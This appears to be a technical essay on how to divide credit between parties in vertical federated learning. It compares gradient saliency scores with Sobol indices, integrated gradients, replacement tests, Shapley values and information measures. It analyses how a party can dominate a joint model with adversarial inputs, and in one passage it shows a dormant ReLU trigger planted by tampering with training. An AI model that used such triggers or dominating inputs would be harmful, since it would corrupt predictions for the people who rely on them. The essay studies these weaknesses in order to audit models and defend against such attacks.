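| Input | Total Sobol index | Upper limit from derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.165 | 7.98 |
| 9 | 0.192 | 0.230 |
| 11 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 14 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

The low limits correctly rule out inputs 11 and 14. The limit for input 3 is useless because a share cannot exceed 1, and ranking the inputs by their limits would wrongly put input 3 far above input 9. An analyst can use derivatives to dismiss an input but not to compare the important ones.

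How much computation the derivative-based measure saves depends on how the analyst calculates the derivatives. With finite differences, the test took 210,000 runs of the function, about as many as it takes to estimate all the Sobol indices once. Lamboni and colleagues repeated the Sobol estimates 20 times to measure their error. In a neural network, one backward pass gives all the derivatives for a customer, so the derivative-based measure should need much less computation there.

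Independence is a strong assumption for joint models, because a customer's bank balance and shopping habits are related. The inequality for one fixed lender input holds without it, as long as both of its sides use the same distribution of bank records. The analyst has to decide whether that distribution covers all customers or only those who resemble the customer in question, because the two choices may give different answers.

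The limit's usefulness also depends on finding a small enough constant. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) shows how to calculate the exact constant for an input confined to an interval and applies the method to a hydrological problem. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) studies such constants for a family of distributions for several inputs at once.

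### Customers in separate groups

The guarantee breaks down when the bank's customers fall into distinct groups. Suppose 98% of them have b very close to +2, and the other 2%, who have a fraud record, have b very close to −10. With a = 6, the probability of repayment is 0.9997 for the first group and 0.018 for the second, and its variance is about 0.019. The mean squared gradient is about 0.000006, so C would have to be at least 3,000. If b were normally distributed with the same variance, C would be only 2.8. An analyst who wrongly assumed a normal distribution would get a limit about a thousand times too low.

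If the gap contains no customers, no finite constant works. A model could be flat within each group and change only in the gap between them. The gradient would then be zero at every customer, even though the two groups got different results.

A few customers in the gap make the constant finite but leave it too large to be of much use. Suppose one in 10,000 customers falls in the gap, and these customers are spread evenly between −10 and +2. The smaller share is about 0.02 and the density about 0.000008, so the rule of Lamboni and colleagues gives a constant of about 23 million. That rule overstates the constant here, but even the smallest constant that works is at least 28,000, because a model whose output rises evenly across the gap needs one that large. The mean squared gradient is now about 0.0000077, so the best limit on the variance is no lower than 0.22, and the variance of a probability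 can never exceed 0.25 anyway.

Groups also make the average hard to estimate. With the gap empty, the 2% of customers with a fraud record account for 98% of the mean squared gradient, because the curve is steeper at b = −10. A random sample of 20 bank records, the number Pang and colleagues used in their main attacks, would include none of these customers about two times in three. The estimated average would then be more than 50 times too low.

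Real organisations' data may often have gaps of this kind. Yes-or-no fields split customers into groups, and a rare but serious event, such as fraud or bankruptcy, can set a small group far apart from the rest.

### Decision trees and maximums

Some models have no useful gradient. Consider a decision tree with a single rule that sets the probability of repayment to 0.9 if the customer's income at the bank is above average and 0.2 otherwise. The output is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the derivative is zero for everyone except a customer exactly at the average. But if half of the customers are on each side, the variance over the bank's inputs is 0.12, and swapping one customer's record for another's changes the result half of the time. The Poincaré inequality does not apply because the output jumps. Boosted trees and random forests add up many trees, which adds more jumps. Pang and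 colleagues discuss tree-based versions of vertical federated learning in an appendix.

Finite differences can detect a jump, but only for customers close to it. If income has a standard normal distribution and the analyst raises it by 0.1, about 4% of customers cross the threshold. Their estimated derivative is 7, and everyone else's is zero. In a sample of 20 customers, there is a 44% chance that none crosses. A step of 0.01 raises that chance to 92%, and any customer who crosses gets an estimate of 70. Shrinking the step doesn't make the estimate converge, as it would with a smooth model.

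The maximum, one of the rules that Ceballos and colleagues tested for merging embeddings, is a milder case. Suppose each embedding has one entry, a = 3 from the lender and b = 2 from the bank. The server keeps max(a, b), which is 3, so the derivative is 1 for the lender and zero for the bank. Raising b to 2.9 leaves the result at 3, but raising it to 5 increases the result to 5.

Averaging over customers solves this problem if the bank's inputs have no gaps. If b is spread evenly between 0 and 10, with a still at 3, the bank's derivative is 1 for the 70% of customers with b above 3 and 0 for the rest, so the mean squared derivative is 0.7. The constant for a uniform distribution is the squared range divided by π², or about 10.1 here. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of 7.1 on the variance, which is actually 5.4. A zero for one customer can therefore be correct for that customer's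 current record but be very weak evidence about the bank's overall influence.

### Information that both parties hold

Suppose the lender and the bank both know the customer's income, measured on the same scale. The following three models treat all real customers identically, because the two copies of the income always match:

- sigmoid(income at lender)
- sigmoid(½ · income at lender + ½ · income at bank)
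- sigmoid(4 · income at lender − 3 · income at bank)

At s = 0.5, the bank's saliency score, taken as the plain derivative, is 0 in the first model, 0.125 in the second and 0.75 in the third. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of these models, and which one training produces may depend on the random starting weights or on details of the training method. The bank's zero in the first model is correct in that replacing the bank's copy of the income would not change the output. But it does not show that the bank's data are uninformative, because a model trained without the lender could predict equally well from the bank's copy.

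*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) describes the same problem for images. A saliency method may mark all the information relevant to a class or only the minimum the model needs, and users often do not know which. Parties can also substitute for each other, as they did in the tests by Ceballos and colleagues.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. The proof assumes only that equally good models can use the features in different orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must either change between models, which makes it unstable, or leave the features tied, which makes it incomplete. The size of the effect depends on the training method. For boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two features with correlation ρ, which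 is about 5 when ρ is 0.9. For the lasso, a form of regression that drops features it does not need, the ratio is infinite. Ranking the lender above the bank may therefore reflect a choice made in training, which an auditor could check by retraining the model several times.

A zero score also doesn't show that the things the bank records have no effect on the real outcome. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that published papers have interpreted attributions as causal effects, which requires separate, strong assumptions about how the data arose. In the first of the three models, the income recorded at the bank has no effect on the prediction, but the customer's income may well affect whether they repay.

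### Triggers that ordinary customers never set off

A ReLU is a common part of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. It can hide an input completely. Let z be one of the bank's fields, and suppose it lies between −3 and 3 for every real customer. The joint model computes

score = sigmoid(a + b + 20 · ReLU(z − 5))

For every real customer, the ReLU returns zero, and the derivative with respect to z is also zero. If someone enters z = 6, the model adds 20 to the sum. This would raise the score of an applicant with a + b = −4 from 0.018 to almost exactly 1.

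Averaging does not help here, and neither does replacing z with its value for another real customer, because all of those values leave the trigger inactive. The Poincaré inequality still holds, with both sides zero for z, and correctly implies that z has no influence among ordinary records. The danger comes from records outside that range, which can activate the trigger. Someone who tampers with training can plant such a trigger, and Pang and colleagues cite earlier work that inserted these backdoors into vertical federated learning.

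### Does integrating the gradient solve the problem?

The best-known answer to saturation is to add up gradients along a path instead of taking only the one at its end. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. To exclude such results, the paper proposes an axiom called sensitivity, which the plain gradient violates. It requires that if an input and a reference point, the baseline, differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.

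Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. For the bank's b, with a baseline value of b′, the result is

(b − b′) · average derivative in b along the line

The attributions for all features add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also required that two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same attributions. The plain gradient meets this requirement, but a saliency score taken at the embeddings does not, because it depends on the scale of the embeddings.

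For the saturated customer with a = 6 and b = +2, the answer depends strongly on the baseline.

| Baseline | Integrated gradient for b |
|---|---|
| a = 6, b = −10 | 0.98 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0.125 |
| a = 6, b = 0 | 0.002 |

In the first and last rows, only b differs from the baseline, so by completeness its score equals the change in output when b is replaced by its baseline value. Integrated gradients therefore detects saturation only if the baseline lies outside the flat region. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero prediction, such as a black image for an object classifier. The right baseline for an "absent" bank record is less obvious. An average customer is perhaps the most natural choice, but the model's output may be just as saturated for that customer as for the one under study.

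Integrated gradients avoided the blank maps in the digit experiment from *Null importance*, but the method fails when the function is flat along the whole path from the baseline to the input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a proposal for explaining language models, gives the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). Both derivatives are zero at x₁ = x₂ = 0 and along any line to that point from a baseline where x₁ + x₂ is below 2. The dormant trigger in z has the same structure, so integrated gradients would miss it for any baseline taken from real customers.

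The theoretical case for the method is also more qualified now. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients was the only path method to treat symmetric features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and replaces them with new sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for sufficiently smooth models, every method that meets three common axioms gives nearly the same result as the gradient multiplied by the input. Large differences from the gradient should therefore occur mainly where the model bends sharply between the baseline and the input, as in the first row of the table.

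### Sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests of whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method whose maps stay the same under these changes cannot explain what the model has learned.

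The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps barely changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals.

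Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain these failures. A digit fills most of its picture, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both correctly highlight it. They therefore built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the correct photograph for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for untrained networks. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a saliency method must depend on the model, but they consider the original test too weak to choose between methods.

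Later work still uses the test but relies on it less. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticised starting the randomisation at the output layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges these shortcomings and uses the test only alongside others. It gave random weights to the last three layers of an image classifier and found that the similarity between the old and new saliency maps was between 0.19 and 0.42 on three measures. For one of the paper's own methods, though, two of these measures stayed near 1.

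These results are mildly reassuring because the party score uses the plain gradient. They show that the score depends on the model, but they do not test whether a low score means low influence. In the saturated HeteroLR example, the derivative of 0.0003 would change if the model's weights were randomized, but it is still a poor guide to what happens at b = −10.

Auditors could adapt the test to parties by comparing the ratio between the parties' scores with trained weights and with random ones. If the ratio is about the same, it may reflect the number and scale of the parties' features more than anything the model has learned. For example, a party with 392 pixels would probably outscore one with ten columns even in an untrained network.

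A more direct check is to disable part of a network and measure the damage. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) did this with components of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and ranked the components both by gradient size and by the damage from disabling each one. The two rankings agreed fairly well on a task of reversing sequences, with a correlation of 0.72, but on sorting the correlation was only 0.27, and −0.18 in one training run. Some components with low gradients were essential. Similar disagreements seem possible between parties, since a party's local model is also a component whose output feeds into a larger network. However, the tasks here were artificial, and the components had all learned from the same input.

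### The impossibility theorems

The plain gradient can miss large changes, but methods that compare the input with a baseline can do worse. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows this for methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others, have both properties. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorems do not apply to it.

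A model with a single input illustrates the idea behind the proof. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(b) − f(b′), the difference between the output at the customer's value and at the baseline. Suppose the output is 0.50 at the baseline b′ = 0 and 0.88 at the customer's value b = 2, so the attribution is 0.38. One model might rise steadily through b = 2, while another might peak at 0.95 when b = 1 and be falling at b = 2. Both give the same attribution, but a customer who wants a higher score should raise b under the first model and lower it under the second.

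Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that, for any attribution value and any pattern of behaviour near a customer, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot be sure of doing better than guessing when deciding which of two patterns the model follows. In particular, an attribution of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature.

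This is a worst-case result, and attributions may be more reliable for ordinarily trained models than for the ones in the proof. To address this objection, Bilodeau and colleagues studied the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. They proved that, under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks, picked 20 test examples, and recorded how the output changed when they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then tried to predict from the attributions alone whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that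 feature.

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost all of these experiments. The gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often simple enough for the gradient to remain accurate over a wider range. If so, a saliency score would be more reliable for a bank and a lender with a few columns each than for parties that hold images. They also proved that the gradient is always correct about sensitivity when the change in the input is small enough, but a lender has no theorem for determining in advance whether 10% of a feature's range is small enough for its own model.

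Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model many times instead. Suppose the model's output changes by at most one unit per unit of input, and the question is whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, testing five randomly chosen values would reveal such an effect with a probability of 92% and would never produce a false alarm. But the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% would take roughly 20,000 runs.

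A party with hundreds of features therefore has too many possible records to search them all. Testing only the records that the bank holds takes far fewer predictions. In the example with two groups of customers, a random sample of 150 records has a 95% chance of including at least one from the 2% group, and each record takes one ordinary prediction with the lender's input held fixed. A record from that group would clearly show the change from 0.9997 to 0.018. The same sample would not find the dormant trigger, because none of the bank's customers has z above 5.

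## Can saliency scores divide the credit among parties?

The simplest way to turn saliency scores into payments is to divide each party's score by the total:

share(bank) = saliency(bank) / [saliency(bank) + saliency(lender)]

In the earlier logistic regression, the absolute weights add up to 2.6 for the lender and 1.3 for the bank, so the lender would get two thirds of the fee and the bank one third. Pang and colleagues used shares like these to estimate how much money an attacker could take from the other party.

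Dividing by the total hides how large the scores were. For a customer with a = 6 and b = +2, the lender scores 0.0009 and the bank 0.0004. The split is still two to one, although a small change in either party's data would barely change the prediction. The calculation also doesn't use the true label, so a party whose data push the model towards wrong answers can receive as much credit as one whose data correct it.

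### What changes a share besides influence

A party can raise its share of the credit by changing its units, without changing any prediction. The bank's earlier gradient of (0.08, −0.05) for income and debt gives it a score of 0.13. Suppose the lender also scores 0.13. If the bank had recorded income in units twice as large, the first entry would be 0.16, the bank's score would be 0.21, and its share would be 62% instead of 50%. The parties could agree to divide every feature by its standard deviation, but the scores would still depend on how each party cleans its data. A few extreme incomes raise the standard deviation, so one unit of scaled income stands for more money and the derivative per unit is larger. A bank paid according to its share therefore has a reason to leave the extreme values in.

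Adding features can also raise a party's share. Suppose the bank adds 100 columns of random numbers, and training gives each a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. The sum of the bank's absolute weights rises from 1.3 to 2.3, while the lender's stays at 2.6, so the bank's share rises from 33% to 47%. If all the columns are independent and on a standard scale, the random ones add only about 1% to the variance of b, because their effects mostly cancel. Swapping one customer's record for another's would therefore show almost no gain in the bank's influence.

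A party's share also depends on where the derivative is taken. In the earlier split network, the bank scored 0.068 at its features but 0.16 at its embedding. Suppose the lender scores 0.068 at its features and 0.04 at its embedding. For the same prediction, the bank would get half of the fee if it were divided by the feature scores and 80% if it were divided by the embedding scores.

The class-score variance can distort the split further. For the applicant whose approval and rejection probabilities were tied, the bank's saliency score was zero and the lender's was 0.021. The lender would get the whole fee, although only the bank's feature could easily break the tie.

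### A fixed split in logistic regression

In two-class joint logistic regression (HeteroLR), the split cannot respond to the customer at all. Both parties' scores contain the same factor, s(1 − s), which cancels in the division. If w is a party's list of weights, then

share(lender) = ‖w(lender)‖₁ / (‖w(lender)‖₁ + ‖w(bank)‖₁)

This formula does not depend on the inputs. The same holds for the L2 norm, and for the derivative of the class-score variance except at an exact tie between the class scores, where both parties' saliency scores are zero. A bank would earn the same share when its records reveal a fraud as when they show an unremarkable account. The parties could therefore agree on the split when training ends, without calculating it for each prediction.

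This also means an attacker cannot raise its share by altering its input. If the lender sends a = 12, both saliency scores fall almost to zero, and the lender's share stays at two thirds.

### The reported reward estimates

Pang and colleagues nevertheless reported that attackers gained large shares on every dataset, including one with two-class logistic regression. The systems they tested had no module for calculating rewards, so the researchers estimated the rewards from the L1 norm of each party's saliency map. They compared normal inputs with adversarial dominating inputs (ADIs), which they had altered within limits so that the joint model gave the attacker's label for at least 95% of the other party's inputs.

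| Dataset | Model | Attacker's share of the features | Attacker's reward, normal inputs | Attacker's reward, ADIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with text tags (NUS-WIDE) | Split network | 0.39 | 0.492 | 0.859 |
| Credit records (Credit) | Logistic regression, two classes | 0.57 | 0.457 | 0.856 |
| Vehicles (Vehicle) | Logistic regression, four classes | 0.50 | 0.504 | 0.784 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Split network | 0.50 | 0.429 | 0.833 |
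| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Split network | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.748 |

With normal inputs, the parties split the reward roughly in half. The number of features does not explain the differences in their shares, since the attacker holds more than half of the features in the credit data but gets less than half of the reward. With ADIs, the other party's reward on the credit data falls from 0.543 to 0.144.

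A plain ratio of gradient norms cannot produce the shift on the credit data. The attacker's score would have to rise from 0.84 times the other party's to 5.9 times, but in that model the ratio depends only on the weights. Some further step must be involved, but Pang and colleagues call the rewards "normalized" without explaining how. They may have multiplied each derivative by its feature's value. If the absolute products of weight and value add up to 1 for the attacker and 1.2 for the other party, the attacker's share is 45%. Raising the attacker's total to 7 increases the share to 85%. Estimating the derivatives with coarse finite differences could also change the ratio. Pang and colleagues' published code may show what they did.

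The vehicle case is less clear. With four classes, each feature has a separate weight for each class, and a party's gradient mixes these weights in proportions that depend on the current probabilities. If one party's features mainly separate buses from cars and the other's mainly separate two kinds of car, the balance between the parties' gradients can change with the input. Plain gradients could therefore produce a shift from 0.504 to 0.784.

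Even if the normalisation were clear, the rewards under attack would overstate the other party's influence on the label. On these five datasets, for the inputs that met the 95% threshold, the joint model gave a label other than the attacker's for only about 0.5% to 3% of the other party's inputs on average, yet that party would still receive an estimated 14% to 25% of the fee.

### A picture and a question

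The results of the gradient and replacement methods differed most in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. In the joint model, a kind of split network, one party held the images and tags for the objects in them, and the other held the questions. Pang and colleagues first used gradients to divide the reward between the parties. They then replaced the image or the question with another from the dataset and observed how the answer changed.

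| Measure | Image party, normal inputs | Question party, normal inputs | Image party, ADIs | Question party, ADIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.279 | 0.721 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| Replacement | 0.511 | 0.489 | 1 | 0 |

Gradient scores give the question party most of the credit, including 65% when the image alone determines the answer. Measuring influence by replacing each party's input gives the two parties about equal credit with normal inputs and the image party all of it when it attacks.

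Pang and colleagues blame the nature of text, because small changes to a question's numbers don't produce another readable question. That is plausible, but the units could also be responsible. Different networks produced the two parties' inputs, a table of 50 by 2,054 numbers for the image party and one of 128 by 512 for the question party. If the numbers for words typically vary less than those for images, a step of one unit is a much bigger change for a question than for an image. Dividing each number by its standard deviation before comparing the parties would help separate the two explanations.

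The replacement figures also call for caution because the test counted an image as dominating only if it forced the attacker's answer for all of its own questions, typically three to ten. If the replacement questions came from that same set, the question party's share was zero by definition. Random replacement can also create odd pairs, such as a question about the colour of a bus with a picture of a kitchen. The model's answers to such pairs are weak evidence of how it uses the questions people actually ask.

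#### Shares in other image-and-text models

Models that read images and text together divide both into small units called tokens, and a picture usually supplies many more of them than a question. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) calculates the two shares from integrated gradients, with a black image and blank text as the baseline. It adds up the absolute scores of the tokens in each group:

image total = sum of |integrated gradient| over all image tokens

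If a party's total is the sum of its tokens' absolute scores, it depends on how finely the model divides the image. Suppose 250 image tokens score +0.001 each, another 250 score -0.001 each, and ten text tokens score +0.05 each. Both totals are 0.5, so each party gets half of the credit. With the signs kept, however, the image scores sum to zero, while the text scores still sum to 0.5.

Researchers disagree on whether to correct for such differences. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports that methods for scoring text tokens give biased results when applied directly to images. It therefore compares each token with the average of its own group and calibrates the image and text scores before ranking them together. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) tried giving images and text equal weight in a related task, tracing a model's outputs back to its training examples. This correction had little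 effect because images and text activated many of the same directions inside the model. The final method therefore omits it. Local models that parties train separately may not have this overlap.

The balance can also vary greatly from one input to the next. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses gradient scores to steer a model's behaviour, counted how many of the highest-scoring tokens came from the image. Image tokens made up more than 80% of them in 26.15% of the samples, and the remaining samples were mixed or dominated by text. An average share such as 0.279 could therefore describe very few of the individual predictions it was calculated from.

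### Replacement and removal

In their survey, Cui and colleagues sort the alternatives in vertical federated learning (VFL) into four types. Shapley values average a party's effect over all the groups of partners it could join. Leave-one-out methods compare results with and without a party. Individual methods rate each party's own data, for example by how much it reveals about the outcome. Interaction-based methods use learned feature weights, correlations or the number of times a decision tree uses a feature. None of the 22 methods in the survey's table uses the size of the output's gradient with respect to a party's input as its measure.

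Replacement is the closest substitute for a saliency score, because it also applies to a single prediction by a trained model. For the bank, the effect is

effect(bank) = mean of |f(x(lender), x(bank)) − f(x(lender), x′(bank))|

where x′(bank) is another customer's bank record. (The squared version, averaged over customers, leads to the Sobol index.) With a = 0 and b = +2, and with half of the other customers at +2 and half at −2, the effect is 0.38. The lender's effect comes from the same calculation with the roles exchanged, and dividing by the sum gives shares.

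Measuring the replacement effect takes a modest amount of computation. With 20 replacement records for each party, every prediction needs 40 more runs of the server model. The bank can compute the embeddings of its 20 records once and reuse them for every customer, because its local model does not depend on what the lender sends. The replacement effect also stays the same if the bank changes its units and the model's weights adjust to match.

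Leave-one-out methods measure a party's value to the whole model. If U is a measure of performance such as accuracy, then

value(bank) = U(lender and bank) − U(lender alone)

Suppose a model with both parties is 80% accurate, the lender alone reaches 70%, the bank alone 65%, and guessing gives 50%. Leave-one-out values each party by the accuracy lost without it, so the bank gets 10 points and the lender 15. These total 25 points, but the joint model gained 30 over guessing. The total falls short because leave-one-out gives too little credit for information that both parties hold. In the extreme case, where each party alone could reach 80%, both would get zero. Cui and colleagues make the same objection for duplicated or very similar participants.

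A lender buying data may not care about this fault. It already has its own records, and often the true labels too, so the bank's data is worth at most what the extra 10 points of accuracy earn. The two sides must negotiate how to divide that gain. One system in the survey starts from the performance gain and lets the parties bargain over the price. Another uses a rule from the Talmud for dividing a bankrupt estate.

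### Shapley values with two parties

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. Imagine that the parties join one at a time. Each gets credit for the improvement it brings when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. With two parties there are only two orders, so

value(bank) = ½ · [U(bank) − U(neither)] + ½ · [U(both) − U(lender)]

In the accuracy example, the bank adds 15 points when it joins first and 10 when it joins second, for an average of 12.5. The lender adds 20 when it joins first and 15 when it joins second, for an average of 17.5. The two averages add up to the full 30 points, and the bank's share is 42%. Two parties with identical information would get equal credit instead of none.

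The same formula can divide a single prediction if U is the model's output and an absent party's input is set to a reference value. The table gives the bank's share for a customer with b = +2, first when the lender sends a = 6 and then when it sends a = 12 to dominate the model. The weights are the same as before, and the lender's reference is always a = 0.

| Measure | Bank's share at a = 6 | Bank's share at a = 12 |
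|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Removal (one sum reset to 0) | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Shapley, reference b = 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Shapley, reference b = −2 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Shapley, reference b = +2 | 0 | 0 |

Saliency and Shapley values give similar shares in the third row by coincidence, since changing the parties' units would change the saliency shares but not the Shapley shares. The last row shows how much the shares depend on the choice of reference customer. If the reference customer has the same record as the actual one, the bank has added nothing and gets no credit. One remedy is to average over many real customers. A method in the survey defines U as the expected output given the features of the parties present, minus the overall expected output.

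The Shapley share hardly changes when the lender dominates the model. At a = 12, the bank's record has almost no effect alongside the lender's, but without the lender it would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.88, and the Shapley formula gives that case half the weight. A bank would welcome this, because a cheating lender could not take its fee. However, the share would mislead an auditor looking for domination, who should instead keep the lender's input fixed and replace the bank's.

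With n parties, exact Shapley values need results for 2ⁿ groups. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) calls this infeasible for large n. Most approximations average over a random sample of the orders in which parties could join. The problem is less serious in VFL, where Pang and colleagues found that most real designs have two participants and none more than four. Four parties form only 16 groups, so computing the values for a single prediction takes 16 runs of the model. Retraining for every group would require 14 new models besides the full one, which could take a lot of computation for large networks.

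### DC-SHAP, a worked system

Organisations must cooperate to calculate Shapley values across their data, since none of them can run the joint model alone. Bogdanova, Imakura and colleagues (2022) built a system for this, called DC-SHAP, in *Achieving Transparency in Distributed Machine Learning with Explainable Data Collaboration*. It works in a setting related to VFL, where each party compresses its data with a private, irreversible function and sends the result to a central analyst. When the parties hold different features, the analyst joins the compressed records end to end and trains one model on them.

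The system produces two kinds of explanation. A customer, who can usually get their own records from both parties, can ask for the contribution of every feature:

1. The customer obtains a reference value for each feature.
2. The customer makes artificial records in which each feature takes either its real value or its reference value, in every possible combination.
3. Each party compresses its part of these records.
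4. The analyst joins the parts and returns the model's predictions.
5. The customer fits a weighted linear model to the predictions, and its coefficients are the Shapley values.

When one party asks for feature contributions, it sees those of its own features and a single total for the other party. The other party sends only two compressed records, one for the real customer and one for the reference, so its features can only be switched between the two all at once.

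Bogdanova and colleagues tested this on census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each party held six of the twelve features. The full explanation takes 4,096 artificial records per person, but one party's partial explanation takes only 128, because it treats the other party's six features as one. For 100 people, they plotted the partial explanations beside the full ones and judged them consistent, but gave no numerical measure of agreement. Their model made each prediction from the seven most similar people in the training data. The output of such a model normally changes in jumps, so saliency scores would be zero for almost everyone, while Shapley values still work.

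Combining the other party's features helps privacy but can change how the credit is split. Suppose a model approves a loan only if three conditions hold, the bank's records show two of them and the lender's the third, and all three fail in the reference record. If each feature is a player, each gets a third of the credit, so the bank gets two thirds, but if each party is a player, each gets half. In DC-SHAP, the bank's share would be two thirds in its own view and half in the lender's. Both are correct Shapley values, but for different games. To divide a fee, the parties should treat each organisation as one player, because otherwise a bank could raise its share by splitting a condition into two columns.

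Bogdanova and colleagues warn that the method does not suit data with many features, since every added feature doubles the number of combinations. A party with 392 pixels could never try them all. The two-player version avoids this limit, but it still relies on the parties to choose their references honestly. The other party supplies its own reference in compressed form, and a bank that wanted a larger share of the credit could choose an unusually bad customer as its reference.

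### Measures based on information

A party's data can also be valued before anyone trains a joint model. Conditional mutual information measures how much the bank's records reduce uncertainty about the outcome for someone who already has the lender's:

I(bank; outcome | lender) = H(outcome | lender) − H(outcome | lender, bank)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of the customers repay and the lender's records don't help predict who will, so the uncertainty is one bit. If the bank's records give the correct prediction for 90% of the customers who repay and 90% of those who don't, 0.47 bits remain, and the bank is worth 0.53 bits. If the lender already held a copy of the bank's records, the bank would be worth nothing.

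Conditioning on the lender's data matters when information is useful only in combination. Suppose the lender and the bank each hold a yes-or-no flag for every customer, set by independent fair coin flips, and a customer repays exactly when the two flags agree. The bank's flag alone reveals nothing about repayment, but it adds one bit of information once the lender's flag is known. A method that rated each party's data in isolation would give both parties zero. FedValue, one of the systems in the survey, therefore takes the lender's data as given and averages each other party's added information over all joining orders, as in a Shapley value.

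These measures describe the data, so they do not depend on the choice of model or its random starting weights. For the same reason, they cannot show how much the bank affected one prediction or whether the lender sent a dominating input. They are also hard to estimate for images or long lists of features, because few customers share the same combination of values. Comparing private records from several parties requires further protection. FedValue reduces the calculation to counting the customers that different lists have in common, which two servers can do without seeing the lists.

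### Choosing a measure for a fee

Cost is the main advantage of saliency, as the table shows for a model with two parties.

| Measure | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Saliency | One backward pass per prediction |
| Replacement | 40 server runs per prediction, with 20 records for each party |
| Shapley value, trained model | Three more runs per prediction |
| Shapley value or leave-one-out, retrained | Two new models, once |
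| Conditional mutual information | No joint model, but private statistics from both parties |

With one fixed reference, a two-party Shapley value needs only four model outputs, including the prediction itself. Averaging over 20 references takes about 20 times as much computation. Saliency saves too little computation over either method to justify its dependence on units and features, at least for models as small as the credit example.

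No test can yet prove that one way of dividing the credit is correct. Cui and colleagues found no agreed benchmark for comparing the fairness of these methods. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025), a study of federated learning without a central server, says that contributions have no universally accepted true value and uses the Shapley value as its reference. The choice of U is also open. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes giving credit for a model's reliability and resistance to attack as well as its performance, so a party's credit could depend heavily on the standard used.

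In horizontal federated learning, participants train copies of the same model and send in updates to its weights, which some papers call "gradients." *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) studies two Shapley methods and a third that rewards participants whose updates point in the same direction as the combined update. The third method measures agreement during training, so it cannot replace a party's saliency score, which measures how a finished model responds to that party's input.

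The party that calculates the score may also profit from it. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) examines horizontal systems that use secure aggregation to hide individual updates. In these systems, only the participants can compute their own leave-one-out scores, so a selfish one can report any score it likes. A bank that reports its own saliency score or chooses its own reference record has the same opportunity. A contract between a bank and a lender would be safer if it fixed the reference records in advance, had the coordinator run the four predictions, and let both sides repeat the calculation on a sample of customers.

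## How can one party's input make the others count for almost nothing?

In joint logistic regression (HeteroLR), a lender can make the bank's input count for almost nothing by sending a large enough number. Suppose again that b is +2 for half of the bank's customers and −2 for the other half, and that the joint model predicts repayment when the score is above 0.5. The table shows the effect of changing the lender's a.

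| a | Score at b = +2 | Score at b = −2 | Variance over b | Bank records for which the model predicts repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
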